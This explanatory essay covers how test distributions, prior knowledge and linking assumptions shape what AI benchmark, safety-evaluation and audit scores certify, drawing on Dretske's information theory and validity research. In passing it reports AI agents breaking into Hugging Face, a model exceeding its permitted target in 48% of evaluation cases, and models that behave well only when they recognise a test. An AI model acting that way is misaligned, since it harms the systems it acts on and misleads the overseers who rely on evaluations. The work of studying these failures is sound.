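# How the assumed test distribution changes what a benchmark or audit score certifies about an AI model

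## What a test score measures and what it leaves open

A test score for an AI model is a count of its successes and failures on particular inputs, usually given as a percentage. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and buyers compare them. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that claims based on such scores increasingly influence regulation, investment and the use of models in critical systems. Nearly everyone who uses these scores cares about inputs that were not in the test. A hospital that reads a score on exam questions, for example, wants to know how well the model will answer its own patients' questions. Whether the score supports any conclusion about those questions depends on how the testers chose their inputs, and on further assumptions that the percentage does not show.

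Interpreting a score is a separate task from producing one. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that work on AI measurement, leaves the interpretation of results out of its guide to automated evaluations.

### Benchmarks, safety evaluations and audits

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that different people can run it on different models and compare the results. The GDPx benchmark, which the analyst firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, has 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they left out government and real estate because they wanted to follow the fields in which the most advanced models will have the most effect. A team with a different purpose would have picked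 different tasks, and the same models would probably have scored differently.

A safety evaluation tests for harmful or unauthorised behaviour, often with inputs that testers expect to provoke it. OpenAI built one after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to act on. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, did so in 48% of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 0%. OpenAI cautioned in a later addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

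An audit is an examination against a standard by somebody outside the developer's own team. An auditor may look at records, procedures and staff as well as a model's outputs, and a test score may be one part of the resulting finding about a company or product. Auditing of AI models is young. In *Compass and certificate*, the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo counts third-party audits among the partial instruments now emerging, whereas medical devices and aviation already have certificates. Auditors could draw on existing outside testing. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme in which it runs leading models on datasets that their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

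### Average score and expected score

The *test distribution* describes how likely each input is to appear in a test. A tester who draws questions at random from a list knows these probabilities. But many benchmarks consist of tasks that people wrote or collected without random sampling, so a reader who wants to generalise from them has to assume a distribution they might have come from. The *deployment distribution* describes how likely each input is to reach the model in the use that a claim is about. One model can have many deployment distributions, since a tax office and a secondary school will send it different questions.

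Testers sometimes deliberately choose a test distribution that differs from the deployment distribution. For its voice model GPT-Live-1, OpenAI wrote prompts based on its safety policies, converted them to speech, and concentrated on the areas where it thought its existing models were least likely to respond well. It warned that the resulting numbers do not indicate safety across all production traffic, meaning everything users send. With this approach, testers can find weaknesses that would seldom appear in a random sample of ordinary conversations, but the percentage they report does not estimate how often users will encounter a failure.

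Testers compute an *average score* by giving each answer a number, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and dividing the total by the number of questions. The result depends on the rule for scoring answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, and still scored 53%, the highest score up to then. But as DeepLearning.AI reports in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the model ranked at or near the top of various tests when an older model answered the refused questions in its place, and dropped significantly when scorers counted refusals as failures.

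The *expected score* is the average that the model would reach over an endless supply of fresh inputs from a given distribution. Where the inputs fall into types, it is a weighted sum:

expected score = (share of type 1 × success rate on type 1) + (share of type 2 × success rate on type 2) + …

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, make the same distinction in terms of error. Empirical error is the model's error on the benchmark's own data, and expected error is its average error on new instances from a population. To infer expected error from empirical error, they require, among other conditions, that the test data be independent of the model, which rules out training on them, and that there be enough test data. Because expected error depends on the population, a model has an expected score for each distribution of inputs, while one test run yields only a single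 average score.

### The same assistant with two mixes of questions

An assistant answers 1,000 test questions, of which 800 are routine and 200 are hard. It gets 95% of the routine ones right, which makes 760, and 60% of the hard ones, which makes 120. That is 880 right answers and an average score of 88%. Now take a user whose own questions are 20% routine and 80% hard. For this user the expected score is

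0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 60% = 19% + 48% = 67%.

The model and its success rates on each type of question are the same in both cases, and only the mix of questions differs. The model's score falls by 3.5 points for every ten percentage points of the mix that move from routine to hard questions, from 95% when all questions are routine to 60% when all are hard.

The 67% figure depends on a *linking assumption*, a premise that connects results on the test distribution to behaviour on the deployment distribution. Here, the assumption is that the assistant does as well on the user's routine questions as on the test's, and likewise for hard questions. If the test's hard questions were algebra problems and the user's are about contract law, the 60% may not apply to the user's hard questions at all. The 60% is also estimated from only 200 answers, so its confidence interval (the range of values that fit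 the data reasonably well) is wider than that of the 95%.

The user could do this calculation only because the testers reported the two types of question separately. If they had published only the 88% and the mix of questions, the score the user should expect could have been anywhere from 52% to 97%. An assistant that gets every routine question and 40% of the hard ones right scores 88% on this test, but the user should expect 52% from it. An assistant that gets 85% of the routine questions and every hard one right also scores 88%, and the user should expect 97% from it.

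Rankings can turn over for the same reason. Say that a rival assistant gets 90% of routine questions and 75% of hard ones right:

| Mix of questions | Original assistant (95% routine, 60% hard) | Rival (90% routine, 75% hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Test: 80% routine, 20% hard | 88% | 87% |
| User: 20% routine, 80% hard | 67% | 78% |

A buyer who relied on the test would choose the original assistant for its one-point lead, but it would score eleven points lower than the alternative in use. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) generalize this problem in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They place every question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and treat a benchmark as a distribution of weight along that scale. A model's score is then the weighted average of its success rates at each difficulty. If the intended use weights difficulties differently, the gap between two models can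 shrink or grow, and in severe cases their order reverses.

### What it takes to certify a claim

To *certify* a claim about a model, even a modest claim, is to support it to a stated standard of evidence under stated assumptions. The 88% score comes close to certifying that the assistant does well on questions like those in the test, in the same proportions. It certifies very little for a user with mostly hard questions until someone breaks the score down by question type and defends the linking assumption.

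How much a score has to support depends on the decision it informs. Koyejo distinguishes between reading a score as a direction and reading it as a level. A team developing a model mostly needs a direction, to know whether this week's version is better than last week's. Somebody deciding whether a system is safe to release needs a level, because a system can be better than its predecessor and still be unsafe. A score can give the right direction and the wrong level. In Koyejo's example, researchers built a new test set for the image recognition benchmark ImageNet and found that accuracy fell by eleven to fourteen percentage points, while the order of the models held almost perfectly. He treats this only as proof that it can happen, and the rival assistant in the table shows how easily a change of mix can also upset the order.

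A mistake also harms different people depending on how the score is used. Developers who misread a comparison lose a training cycle, but they can usually recover. Koyejo observes that when an unready system meets the threshold for release, the consequences fall on people who had no part in the measurement. A regulator is in a harder position than a firm, because a firm that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot first. This is a good reason to hold the same score to a higher standard when it serves as a certificate than when it guides research.

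### Likelihood ratios and odds

A single result rarely settles a claim. The usual measure of how far it should shift a reader's opinion is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true.

Suppose that an assistant is either fit for a certain job or unfit for it. Fit assistants pass a test 90% of the time and unfit ones 30% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.90 / 0.30 = 3. Before the test, a buyer believes that one in five assistants of this kind is fit. Expressed as odds, that is 1 to 4, one chance of a fit assistant against four of an unfit one. To update, the buyer multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

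odds before the test × likelihood ratio = odds after the test

1/4 × 3 = 3/4

Odds of 3 to 4 correspond to a probability of 3 / (3 + 4), or about 43%. The assistant has passed a fairly good test and is still more likely to be unfit than fit. The buyer would have learned more from a failure. Its likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.70, or one seventh, which lowers the odds from 1 to 4 down to 1 to 28, a probability of about 3%.

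Each further result multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio. If the assistant passes another test of the same quality, and the two results are independent given whether the assistant is fit, the odds become 3/4 × 3 = 9/4, a probability of about 69%. If the second test repeats the same questions, the assistant was nearly certain to pass again whether or not it is fit, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

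### Four things to know before reading a score

How a reader should interpret a test score depends on how the testers chose the inputs, where people will use the model, what the reader already knew, and what information the model has about the test.

The choice of inputs determines the test distribution, and therefore what a high or low score means. OpenAI used other language models to grade whether GPT-5's answers were free of unsafe content, both on an older standard set of conversations and on a new set that it had deliberately made harder. It told readers to expect lower scores on the new set. Someone who saw only the two percentages might well mistake the lower one for a decline in safety.

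Developers of general-purpose models often test them without a specific task in mind, and Stanford HAI complains that people treat benchmark performance as a proxy for real-world usefulness, often without enough evidence. Buyers may be better placed than developers to supply that evidence, since a firm can count last month's queries and see how many were hard.

The reader's *background knowledge*, meaning what they knew before seeing the result, sets their odds before the test. A buyer who has worked with earlier versions of the assistant for years might start at 4 to 1 in favour of fitness. The same pass that left the sceptical buyer at 43% brings this buyer to 12 to 1, or about 92%. The two buyers still disagree, although both have used the result correctly.

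Prior exposure and evaluation awareness can both change the likelihood ratio itself by raising the pass rate of unfit assistants. *Prior exposure* is earlier contact with the questions, their answers or close variants, usually in training. NIST keeps its datasets away from developers to reduce this risk. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise a test, whether or not it says so or acts on it. Suppose that unfit assistants pass 90% of the time, just as fit ones do, because they have seen the answers in training or behave well only when they recognise a test. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 0.90 / 0.90 = 1, so a pass should leave the buyer's odds unchanged at 1 to 4.

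## How the information in a signal depends on what is already known

After seeing the same assistant pass the same test, the sceptical buyer ended at 43% and the experienced buyer at 92%. Philosophers have studied this dependence on prior knowledge in simpler signals, such as fuel gauges, doorbells and footprints. The best-known account is in Fred Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, which explains knowledge as belief caused by information.

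### Dretske's definition

Dretske started from the mathematical theory of communication, which Claude Shannon published in 1948. In that theory, an event generates more information the more possibilities it rules out. Rolling a fair die reduces six equally likely outcomes to one, which generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, where one bit is the information from tossing a fair coin. Dretske wanted to define what a single signal conveys, but Shannon's theory deals mainly with averages over all the messages that a source might send. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) objects that content cannot be averaged. For example, there is no average of the news that his grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married.

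On his definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F (for example, that a tank has petrol in it) if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

The vertical bar means "given", and k stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. Together, the signal and k must make it certain that s is F, but k alone must not. A fuel gauge therefore carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the probability of petrol, given the reading, is 1. So no signal can carry false information. Dretske holds that misinformation is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck.

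He uses a chess example to show how k affects what someone learns. A player learns that the opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If the player already knows that the opponent's other pieces occupy all but one of the remaining squares the knight could have moved to, the player also learns where the knight is. Without that knowledge, the player can rule out only the one square.

### The shell game in bits

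In an example from the 1981 book, a peanut is equally likely to be under any of four shells. One player has turned over shells 1 and 2 and found them empty. A second player, who does not know this, arrives. Together they turn over shell 3, and it is empty too.

Each player receives log₂(1/p) bits of information, where p is the probability that shell 3 is empty, given what that player knew beforehand.

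First player: two shells were left, so p = 1/2 and log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

Newcomer: all four shells were possible, so p = 3/4 and log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits.

The probability that the peanut is under shell 4 rises from 1/2 to 1 for the first player, but only from 1/4 to 1/3 for the newcomer. By Dretske's definition, the empty shell carries the information that the peanut is under shell 4 only to the first player, although both learn that the peanut is not under shell 3.

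A post on the philosophy blog The Informational Turn suggests that one can describe such a game without k by treating all the uncoverings as a single signal. Shell 1 gives 0.42 bits, shell 2 gives log₂(3/2), or 0.58, and shell 3 gives 1, which add up to the 2 bits that anyone needs to pick out one shell from four. The newcomer is behind only because they missed the first part of the signal, which the first player could tell them. This approach works well when k consists of earlier observations that somebody can write down, but it is harder to apply when k includes years of experience that the receiver could not list.

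### Why Dretske insists on certainty

A probability of 1 is a strict requirement. Dretske defends it by arguing that with any lower threshold, a signal could carry the information that each of two facts is true without carrying the information that both are. If the threshold were 0.9, for example, a signal could make each fact 0.91 probable while the probability of both was as low as 0.82.

A lower threshold would also violate Dretske's xerox principle, which holds that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. He calls it this because a perfect copy of a perfect copy loses nothing. If the probability is 0.91 at each of two links, it can fall to about 0.83 from end to end, so the chain can miss a threshold that both links meet.

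Dretske also sees no natural place for a lower threshold. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, a person who knows only this does not know that the ball is red. Dretske sees no reason to say that this person has the information that it is red.

The usual objection is that hardly any signal meets this standard. Andrea Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, calls this the Stringency Problem and considers it the most damaging objection to the definition. A vervet monkey's alarm call does not guarantee that an eagle is near, and a frown does not guarantee that somebody is angry. Yet biologists and psychologists say that such signals carry information, and use this to explain behaviour.

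### Channel conditions

Dretske answers that people calculate these probabilities while holding certain circumstances fixed. The pointer of a voltmeter carries information about the voltage as long as the spring keeps its stiffness and the leads keep their resistance. He calls such circumstances *channel conditions*, and he sets the probability that they vary at 0 when working out what the signal carries. If every logically possible fault counted, including a prankster tampering with the meter, every reading would be noise. By the same reasoning, no refrigerator would ever be empty, because it always contains some dust and air. Dretske admits that deciding what is stable enough to count as a channel condition is partly arbitrary or pragmatic.

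The information a signal carries depends on the actual state of the channel, and an observer can be wrong about that state. Chater (1989), in *Information and Information Processing*, describes a detective who pays little attention to a footprint in a flowerbed because the gardener often walks there. If the gardener has spent the last two weeks working on the rhododendrons instead, the footprint may still carry the information that the murderer escaped through the window. People also make the opposite mistake of trusting a signal that carries no information. In an example from *The Informational Turn*, a clock's battery runs out at 6:30, and somebody looks at the clock at 6:30 the next day. The reading is correct, but the hands would have been in the same position at any other minute. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the probability that it is 6:30, given the reading, is 1/1,440.

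Scarantino doubts that channel conditions rescue the definition. He grants that a doorbell's wiring may count as fixed. But children ring doorbells and run away too often to ignore, so a ringing bell does not make it certain that a visitor is at the door. Dretske could restore certainty by also treating the children's good behaviour as fixed. The certainty would then depend on an assumption that is sometimes false, and anyone relying on the bell would need to know about that assumption.

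### Relative to k and still objective

Dretske holds that information is objective, even though the same signal can inform one person and not another. In a 1988 passage that Scarantino quotes, he points out that people weigh less on the moon than on earth, yet nobody thinks this makes weight subjective. Once k is fixed, the information a signal carries depends on how the signal is related to its source, and neither player can change it by feeling confident. In Dretske's example, a fortune-teller who reads tea leaves and happens to predict somebody's future correctly has received no information about it unless the arrangement of the leaves depends on what that person is going to do.

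Dretske also thinks that k, what the receiver already knows, can in principle be eliminated. That knowledge came from earlier signals, so one can apply the definition to those signals, and to the ones before them, until one reaches signals that required no prior knowledge. Scarantino remarks that, as far as he knows, nobody has worked this out in detail. The gap is serious for Dretske because he wanted to define knowledge in terms of information, and that definition would be circular if information always presupposed knowledge. It matters much less to someone who only wants to interpret a signal and is willing to state what they knew beforehand.

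Chater and Rathkopf both find information to be more relative than Dretske allowed. Chater argues that the information in a signal depends on an idealisation, meaning the possibilities an analyst distinguishes and the probabilities assigned to them. A roll of a die generates 2.6 bits for someone who distinguishes all six faces, but only 1 bit for someone who cares only whether the number is odd or even. Rathkopf, in *Neural Information and the Problem of Objectivity*, adds that the information also depends on what the receiver can distinguish. He imagines an animal with a nerve cell that has separate states for bright light, dusk and darkness. Bright light occurs half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, so a signal carries 1.5 bits on average. If the next cell cannot tell the states for dusk and darkness apart, the animal can use only 1 bit. Rathkopf still thinks such quantities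 can be objective, because experimenters can find out which differences an animal's nervous system responds to, and they need to know this before they can measure the quantities at all.

### Degrees of support

Scarantino keeps the relativity and drops the demand for certainty. On his account, a signal carries information about a state of affairs whenever it changes the probability of that state, relative to background data. He prefers "data" to "knowledge" because they may be hypothetical and nobody has to know them. He measures the change in bits:

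log₂ [ P(state | signal, background data) / P(state | background data) ]

The result is positive if the signal makes the state more probable, negative if it makes the state less probable, and zero if it doesn't change the probability. For the state "the peanut is under shell 4", the result is again 1 bit for the first player and 0.42 bits for the newcomer. Under Dretske's definition, the newcomer does not receive the information that the peanut is under shell 4, but Scarantino can say that the newcomer has received some information in favour of it.

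He reports the final probability alongside the change because either number can mislead on its own. If a symptom doubles the probability of a disease from 1% to 2%, it carries one bit of information, but the patient still almost certainly doesn't have the disease. If a signal raises the probability of one of four equally likely states from 25% to 80%, it carries about 1.7 bits and makes that state by far the most likely.

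A belief that rests on a change in probability may be false, so Scarantino gives up Dretske's plan of defining knowledge through information. He also accepts that information depends on the data a possible recipient already has. He still calls it objective, arguing that the signal and the data together fix the probabilities. This holds only on some views of probability, such as objective Bayesianism, which says that two people with the same evidence cannot reasonably hold different degrees of belief. Subjective Bayesians think that they can, and on their view two readers with identical data could get different amounts of information from the same signal without either being wrong.

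The philosopher Ruth Millikan objects to another consequence, that a signal can carry information about something that is not the case. A false alarm call, for example, raises the probability of an eagle when there is no eagle. Scarantino replies that the call can truly indicate that an eagle is more probable than before without indicating that one is present. This reply is convincing, at least for the kind of evidence that tests provide. A pass on a good test is still evidence of fitness when the assistant is unfit, although the evidence is misleading.

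Scarantino also departs from Dretske in allowing accidental correlations to carry information. Suppose every coin in a man's pocket happens to be silver. Someone who knows this and hears that a certain coin is in the pocket learns that the coin is silver. Dretske would not count this as information, since no law connects the coin's metal to its being in the pocket. Scarantino does, but warns that the correlation is unreliable because putting a copper coin in the pocket would not make it silver.

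### Counterfactuals and perspectives

In 2006, Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin proposed an account that does not use k. On their view, a signal carries information about a state if the signal would not have occurred had the state been different. Dretske had used such conditionals too, as when he said that his thermometer would not read 72°F unless his room was at that temperature. Scarantino says the new account keeps the conditional but drops the requirement that a law of nature support it.

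In the shell game, this account treats both players alike. Shell 3 could have been empty even if the peanut had not been under shell 4, since the peanut might have been under shell 1 or 2. So for neither player does the empty shell 3 carry the information that the peanut is under shell 4, though the three empty shells together do. The account defines a kind of information that does not depend on anybody's beliefs, but it excludes some useful signals. In a reply to Cohen and Meskin, Scarantino objects that it misclassifies genuine cases. If a visitor rings the doorbell while a child stands ready to ring it if no visitor comes, the bell would have rung in either case. The ring therefore fails the test, although for the person inside it still makes a visitor more likely.

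Jerry Seligman's thesis, *Perspectives*, treats information as relative to a channel instead of to a list of known facts. It combines Dretske's work with situation theory, which Jon Barwise and John Perry developed in the early 1980s. Situation theory separates the information that a situation supports, roughly the facts that hold in it, from the information that it carries about other situations. For Seligman, an organism looks at the world from a perspective and can shift to another. What it can learn about other places depends on the channel behind its perspective, and he argues that channels describe the flow of information more sensitively than a single notion of what is possible everywhere. A test record, for example, supports the fact that an assistant answered 880 questions correctly, but whether it carries any information about the assistant's work in a hospital depends on a channel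 between the record and that work.

### The reference class problem

Putting a number on these probabilities requires choosing which cases to count. A single case belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an outcome may differ between them. This is the *reference class problem*. Millikan raises it with a bacterium that uses tiny internal magnets to swim towards water with less oxygen. Among bacteria in the northern hemisphere, a magnet that points north nearly always points the right way. Among bacteria in all the oceans it does so much less often, because in the southern hemisphere there is less oxygen towards the south. A bacterium in the northern hemisphere belongs to both classes, and also to the class of bacteria in any other region that contains it, however arbitrary the region's boundary.

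Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, divides the reference class problem in two. The metaphysical part asks what the probability of a single case really is. Hájek thinks this question dissolves once we treat probability from the start as a relation between two things, so that every probability is the probability of something given something else. The epistemological part asks which of these conditional probabilities a person should rely on, and he concedes that this question remains. Scarantino likewise accepts that signals and states correlate only relative to background data. For an actual organism's behaviour, he follows a suggestion of Millikan's and starts from the cases that this kind of organism has encountered, adding whatever else is relevant.

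The problem arises with AI models whenever somebody asks how likely one particular answer is to be right. Suppose a parent in Lisbon asks an assistant how much of a medicine to give a child. In the tester's records, the assistant got 90% of medical questions right, 80% of questions in Portuguese, and six out of ten questions in Portuguese about children's doses. The parent's question belongs to all three classes. The last class is the closest match, but it has only ten answers, so the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 31% to 83%. A narrower class is usually more relevant but has less data.

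*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for an individual case. A firm that handles thousands of queries a day could benefit, but the parent, who has only one question, still has to decide which of the three figures to trust.

### k and the channel in a test of an AI model

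Applying Dretske's definition to an AI test score means deciding what each term stands for, since he did not write about AI tests. The score is the signal, and the source is the model's ability or its behaviour in use, depending on the claim. The reader's knowledge of the model and the test is k. The channel includes the test distribution and the test conditions, such as the grading software and the tools the model can use.

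On the strict definition, a score carries little information beyond the record itself. If the grading software works, a score of 88% on 1,000 questions makes it certain that the assistant gave 880 correct answers, but not that it is good at anything else. Most people who use scores will have to accept less than certainty, as Scarantino does, but Dretske's warning about chains then applies to them. If a score makes it 91% probable that an assistant has a certain ability, and an assistant with that ability has a 91% probability of doing a job well, both steps meet a 90% standard, but the probability that the assistant does the job well may be only 83%. Anyone who certifies a claim about the job should therefore apply the standard to that claim, not to each step.

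The test distribution plays the part of the scale on a gauge. The assistant that scored 88% got 95% of the routine questions right. A reader who knows this, and who knows the true mix of questions, can work back to its 60% on the hard ones. A reader who believes that half of the questions were routine would get a different success rate h on the hard ones:

0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × h = 88%, so h = 81%.

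The mix of questions is a property of the channel, while the reader's belief about that mix is part of the prior knowledge they use to interpret the score. This reader overestimates the assistant by 21 points because their belief about the mix is false.

What a model has learned changes how probable each score is for a model of its ability, but it is not part of k. In the earlier example, fit assistants pass the test 90% of the time and unfit ones 30% of the time. If half of the unfit assistants have already seen the answers and also pass 90% of the time, the pass rate of unfit assistants rises to 60%, and the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 3 to 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5. The table shows the probability of fitness that each buyer assigns after a pass, along with Scarantino's measure of the change in bits. Both buyers know how many unfit assistants have seen the answers.

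| Buyer | No unfit assistant has seen the answers | Half have | All have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical (20% before the test) | 43%, 1.10 bits | 27%, 0.45 bits | 20%, 0 bits |
| Experienced (80% before the test) | 92%, 0.21 bits | 86%, 0.10 bits | 80%, 0 bits |

The rows differ in k, what the buyer already knows, and the columns differ in the channel. The experienced buyer gets fewer bits because there is less left to learn. For a buyer who is already 80% confident that the assistant is fit, even proof would add only 0.32 bits. In the last column, neither buyer learns anything from a pass, because a pass is equally likely whether or not the assistant is fit. Evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes that it is being tested, can have the same effect.

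A buyer may not know that the answers have leaked. If all unfit assistants have seen them, a sceptical buyer unaware of the leak will still arrive at a 43% probability that the assistant is fit, whereas someone who knew would have stayed at 20%. Dretske's emphasis on the actual channel counts against the buyer, since passing no longer depends on fitness. On Scarantino's account, the pass carries 1.10 bits relative to what the buyer takes for granted and none relative to data that include the leak. Both descriptions are coherent, but Scarantino's shows how a certificate can be correct relative to its issuer's data and worthless to a reader who knows more. An issuer can guard against this by stating the data, much as the first player could tell the newcomer about shells 1 and 2, though an auditor's private knowledge is harder to pass on.

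Testers also have to decide which channel conditions they can assume. It seems reasonable to assume that grading software works if someone has checked it. It is less reasonable to assume that a model has never seen questions that have been public for years, because that excludes a common cause of high scores.

The silver coins example shows the risk in linking assumptions. A firm may notice that every model that passed a certain coding test has also done well on the firm's own software. Given that record, a new model's pass is informative. But if the earlier models did well for reasons that have little to do with the test, the correlation may not hold for the next model, particularly if its developer has trained it to pass tests of this kind. To rely on the correlation, the firm needs some reason to think that the test and its own work require the same abilities.

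## Deciding which claim and which set of questions the score is about

Educational testers were looking for reasons of this kind long before there were AI models to test. A school that selects pupils by an entrance exam needs grounds for believing that the exam and the later lessons require the same abilities. On the *argument-based* view of validity, which Samuel Messick proposed and Michael Kane refined, an exam is not valid or invalid in itself. Validity belongs to an interpretation of the marks, and it depends on how well the evidence supports the argument from the marks to that interpretation. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this view to AI benchmarks. They write the argument as

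M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) stands for the measured performance of a set of models F, A for the assumptions, and I for the inference somebody wants to draw. The scores and the assumptions together must imply the inference.

The assistant answered 880 of 1,000 questions correctly. That count alone implies nothing about question 1,001. Concluding that the assistant will get 88% of similar questions right requires assumptions about where the 1,000 questions came from, and concluding that a law firm should buy it requires several more assumptions. Anyone can satisfy the formula by writing the missing step into A. Adding "Any assistant that scores 88% on this test is good at contract law" makes the inference valid, but finding evidence for A is hard.

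### Four steps from a score to a claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka take a four-step procedure from educational testing:

1. State the inference precisely, including its scope.
2. List the conditions under which the scores would support it.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

Freiesleben and Zezulka try this procedure on ImageNet, the image recognition benchmark. Computer vision researchers would like to infer that a model's error rate on ImageNet reflects its error rate on image classification in general. This requires, among other things, that ImageNet's pictures represent the general task and that models score about as well on other collections of pictures. The evidence for both is poor. Of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, 120 are dog breeds. About a fifth of its pictures have several plausible labels, but the benchmark accepts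 only one. The usual scoring rule gives a model five guesses, so a model that includes a tiger and a shovel among its guesses still gets full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer if another guess is right. Models also do much worse on other collections, though their ranking stays nearly the same. In the fourth step, Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore give up the claim about error rates and keep a claim about rankings: models that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on other image classification tasks.

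The conditions a score must meet depend on the reader's purpose. On WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasting, the machine learning model GraphCast beat the leading conventional system on several key measures. An energy company planning its backup power also needs to know whether those measures reflect the cost of a wrong forecast. Often they do not, because GraphCast tends to hedge at longer range with forecasts that are too smooth, and the standard measures penalise errors about storms too lightly. This matters less to a researcher who only wants to track progress in forecasting.

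### Three conditions for reading a score as an expected score

The most common inference is from a model's average score to its expected score for the population that the questions came from. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* gives three conditions for it:

- The questions are independent of the model.
- The testers drew the questions independently of one another from a single distribution.
- There are enough questions for the average score to come close to the expected score.

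Test questions can stop being independent of a model even if its developers never train on them. If researchers use the same benchmark for years and keep whichever methods score well on it, their models gradually come to fit those particular questions. When researchers re-created ImageNet's test set and accuracy fell, they attributed the fall to subtle differences in how they had collected the pictures rather than to years of adaptation, which was a natural explanation. Adaptation should not have made the gap smaller over time, yet the newer and more accurate models lost less accuracy than the older ones.

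Nobody can directly test whether the questions are independent draws from one distribution, though sometimes they obviously are not. The weather at noon resembles the weather at eleven, so WeatherBench tests models on the most recent year instead of on hours picked at random from the whole record. In most question-and-answer benchmarks, a violation is harder to see because it depends on which population the questions are supposed to represent. A benchmark can easily have enough questions to give a very precise estimate for a population that nobody has described.

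### Claims about a task and claims about an ability

All three conditions concern new questions of the same kind. Many published claims go further and credit a model with an ability such as reasoning. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish these two kinds of claim. The first is about a *criterion*, which a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a certain algebra textbook. The second is about a *construct*, an abstract quality such as mathematical reasoning or trustworthiness, which a tester can measure only indirectly, through indicators.

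Suppose that a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad accurately. One person concludes that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. Another concludes that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. Salaudeen and colleagues find the textbook claim reasonable, since olympiad problems often need similar techniques, and anyone who doubts it can give the model the textbook. There is no such check on the claim about reasoning, so it needs more evidence of more kinds. They name five kinds of validity that a tester may have to examine:

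| Kind of validity | What to ask before moving from olympiad problems to "reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the problems cover everything relevant to reasoning? |
| Criterion | Do scores on them predict results on other accepted tests of reasoning? |
| Construct | Do they measure all of reasoning, and nothing else? |
| External | Does the model do as well with other problems in other formats? |
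| Consequential | Would developers who train for olympiad problems neglect other skills? |

Salaudeen and colleagues also object to discarding a benchmark just because it doesn't support the most ambitious claim made for it. Olympiad scores may be good evidence of a model's algebra ability even if they are weak evidence of its reasoning.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that the argument-based view, which he had applied to benchmarks a year earlier, gives testers too little help with abilities. It requires them to justify their inferences about reasoning but doesn't explain how to work out what reasoning is. He turns to the *nomological network*, an older idea from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. A nomological network sets out how an ability should relate to particular tasks and to other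 abilities, and these relations give the ability its meaning.

For reasoning, Freiesleben starts with a well-supported theory of human intelligence, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. It connects reasoning to tasks such as continuing a number sequence, drawing a conclusion from premises and planning several steps ahead. The tester builds a benchmark for each task and checks that it agrees with other benchmarks for the same task. A weighted average of the task scores becomes the reasoning score. The tester then checks results from many models, where reasoning scores should rise and fall with working memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence scores. If the correlations differ from this, either the benchmarks or the map of how abilities and tasks relate must change. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

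One objection is that a theory of human abilities may not fit a language model. Freiesleben accepts this, but he points out that people who read that a model "reasons" will understand the word as they would for a person, so a human theory is a sensible place to start. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the ability it measures exists and causes the scores. His deeper objection is that correlations of any size cannot show this. Freiesleben replies that it is too hard to establish that such causes exist inside language models for this to be a requirement, and that if they do exist, the correlations should appear anyway.

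In practice, model size may be a bigger problem. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that size predicts performance so strongly that standard statistical methods for inferring abilities from benchmark scores often recover little more than the number of parameters. If larger models do better at nearly everything, scores for reasoning and working memory will correlate even if the two benchmarks have little else in common. The correlations that a network predicts are therefore weak evidence unless the tester has allowed for size. Kearns proposes a model in which size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores with measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, it fitted the data better than the usual factor model and predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than a method based on size trends. This is promising,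 but it comes from a single master's thesis.

### What the makers of 445 benchmarks reported

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often benchmark makers do this sort of work. The team started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini then narrowed them to 522 for people to read. Twenty-nine expert reviewers kept 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

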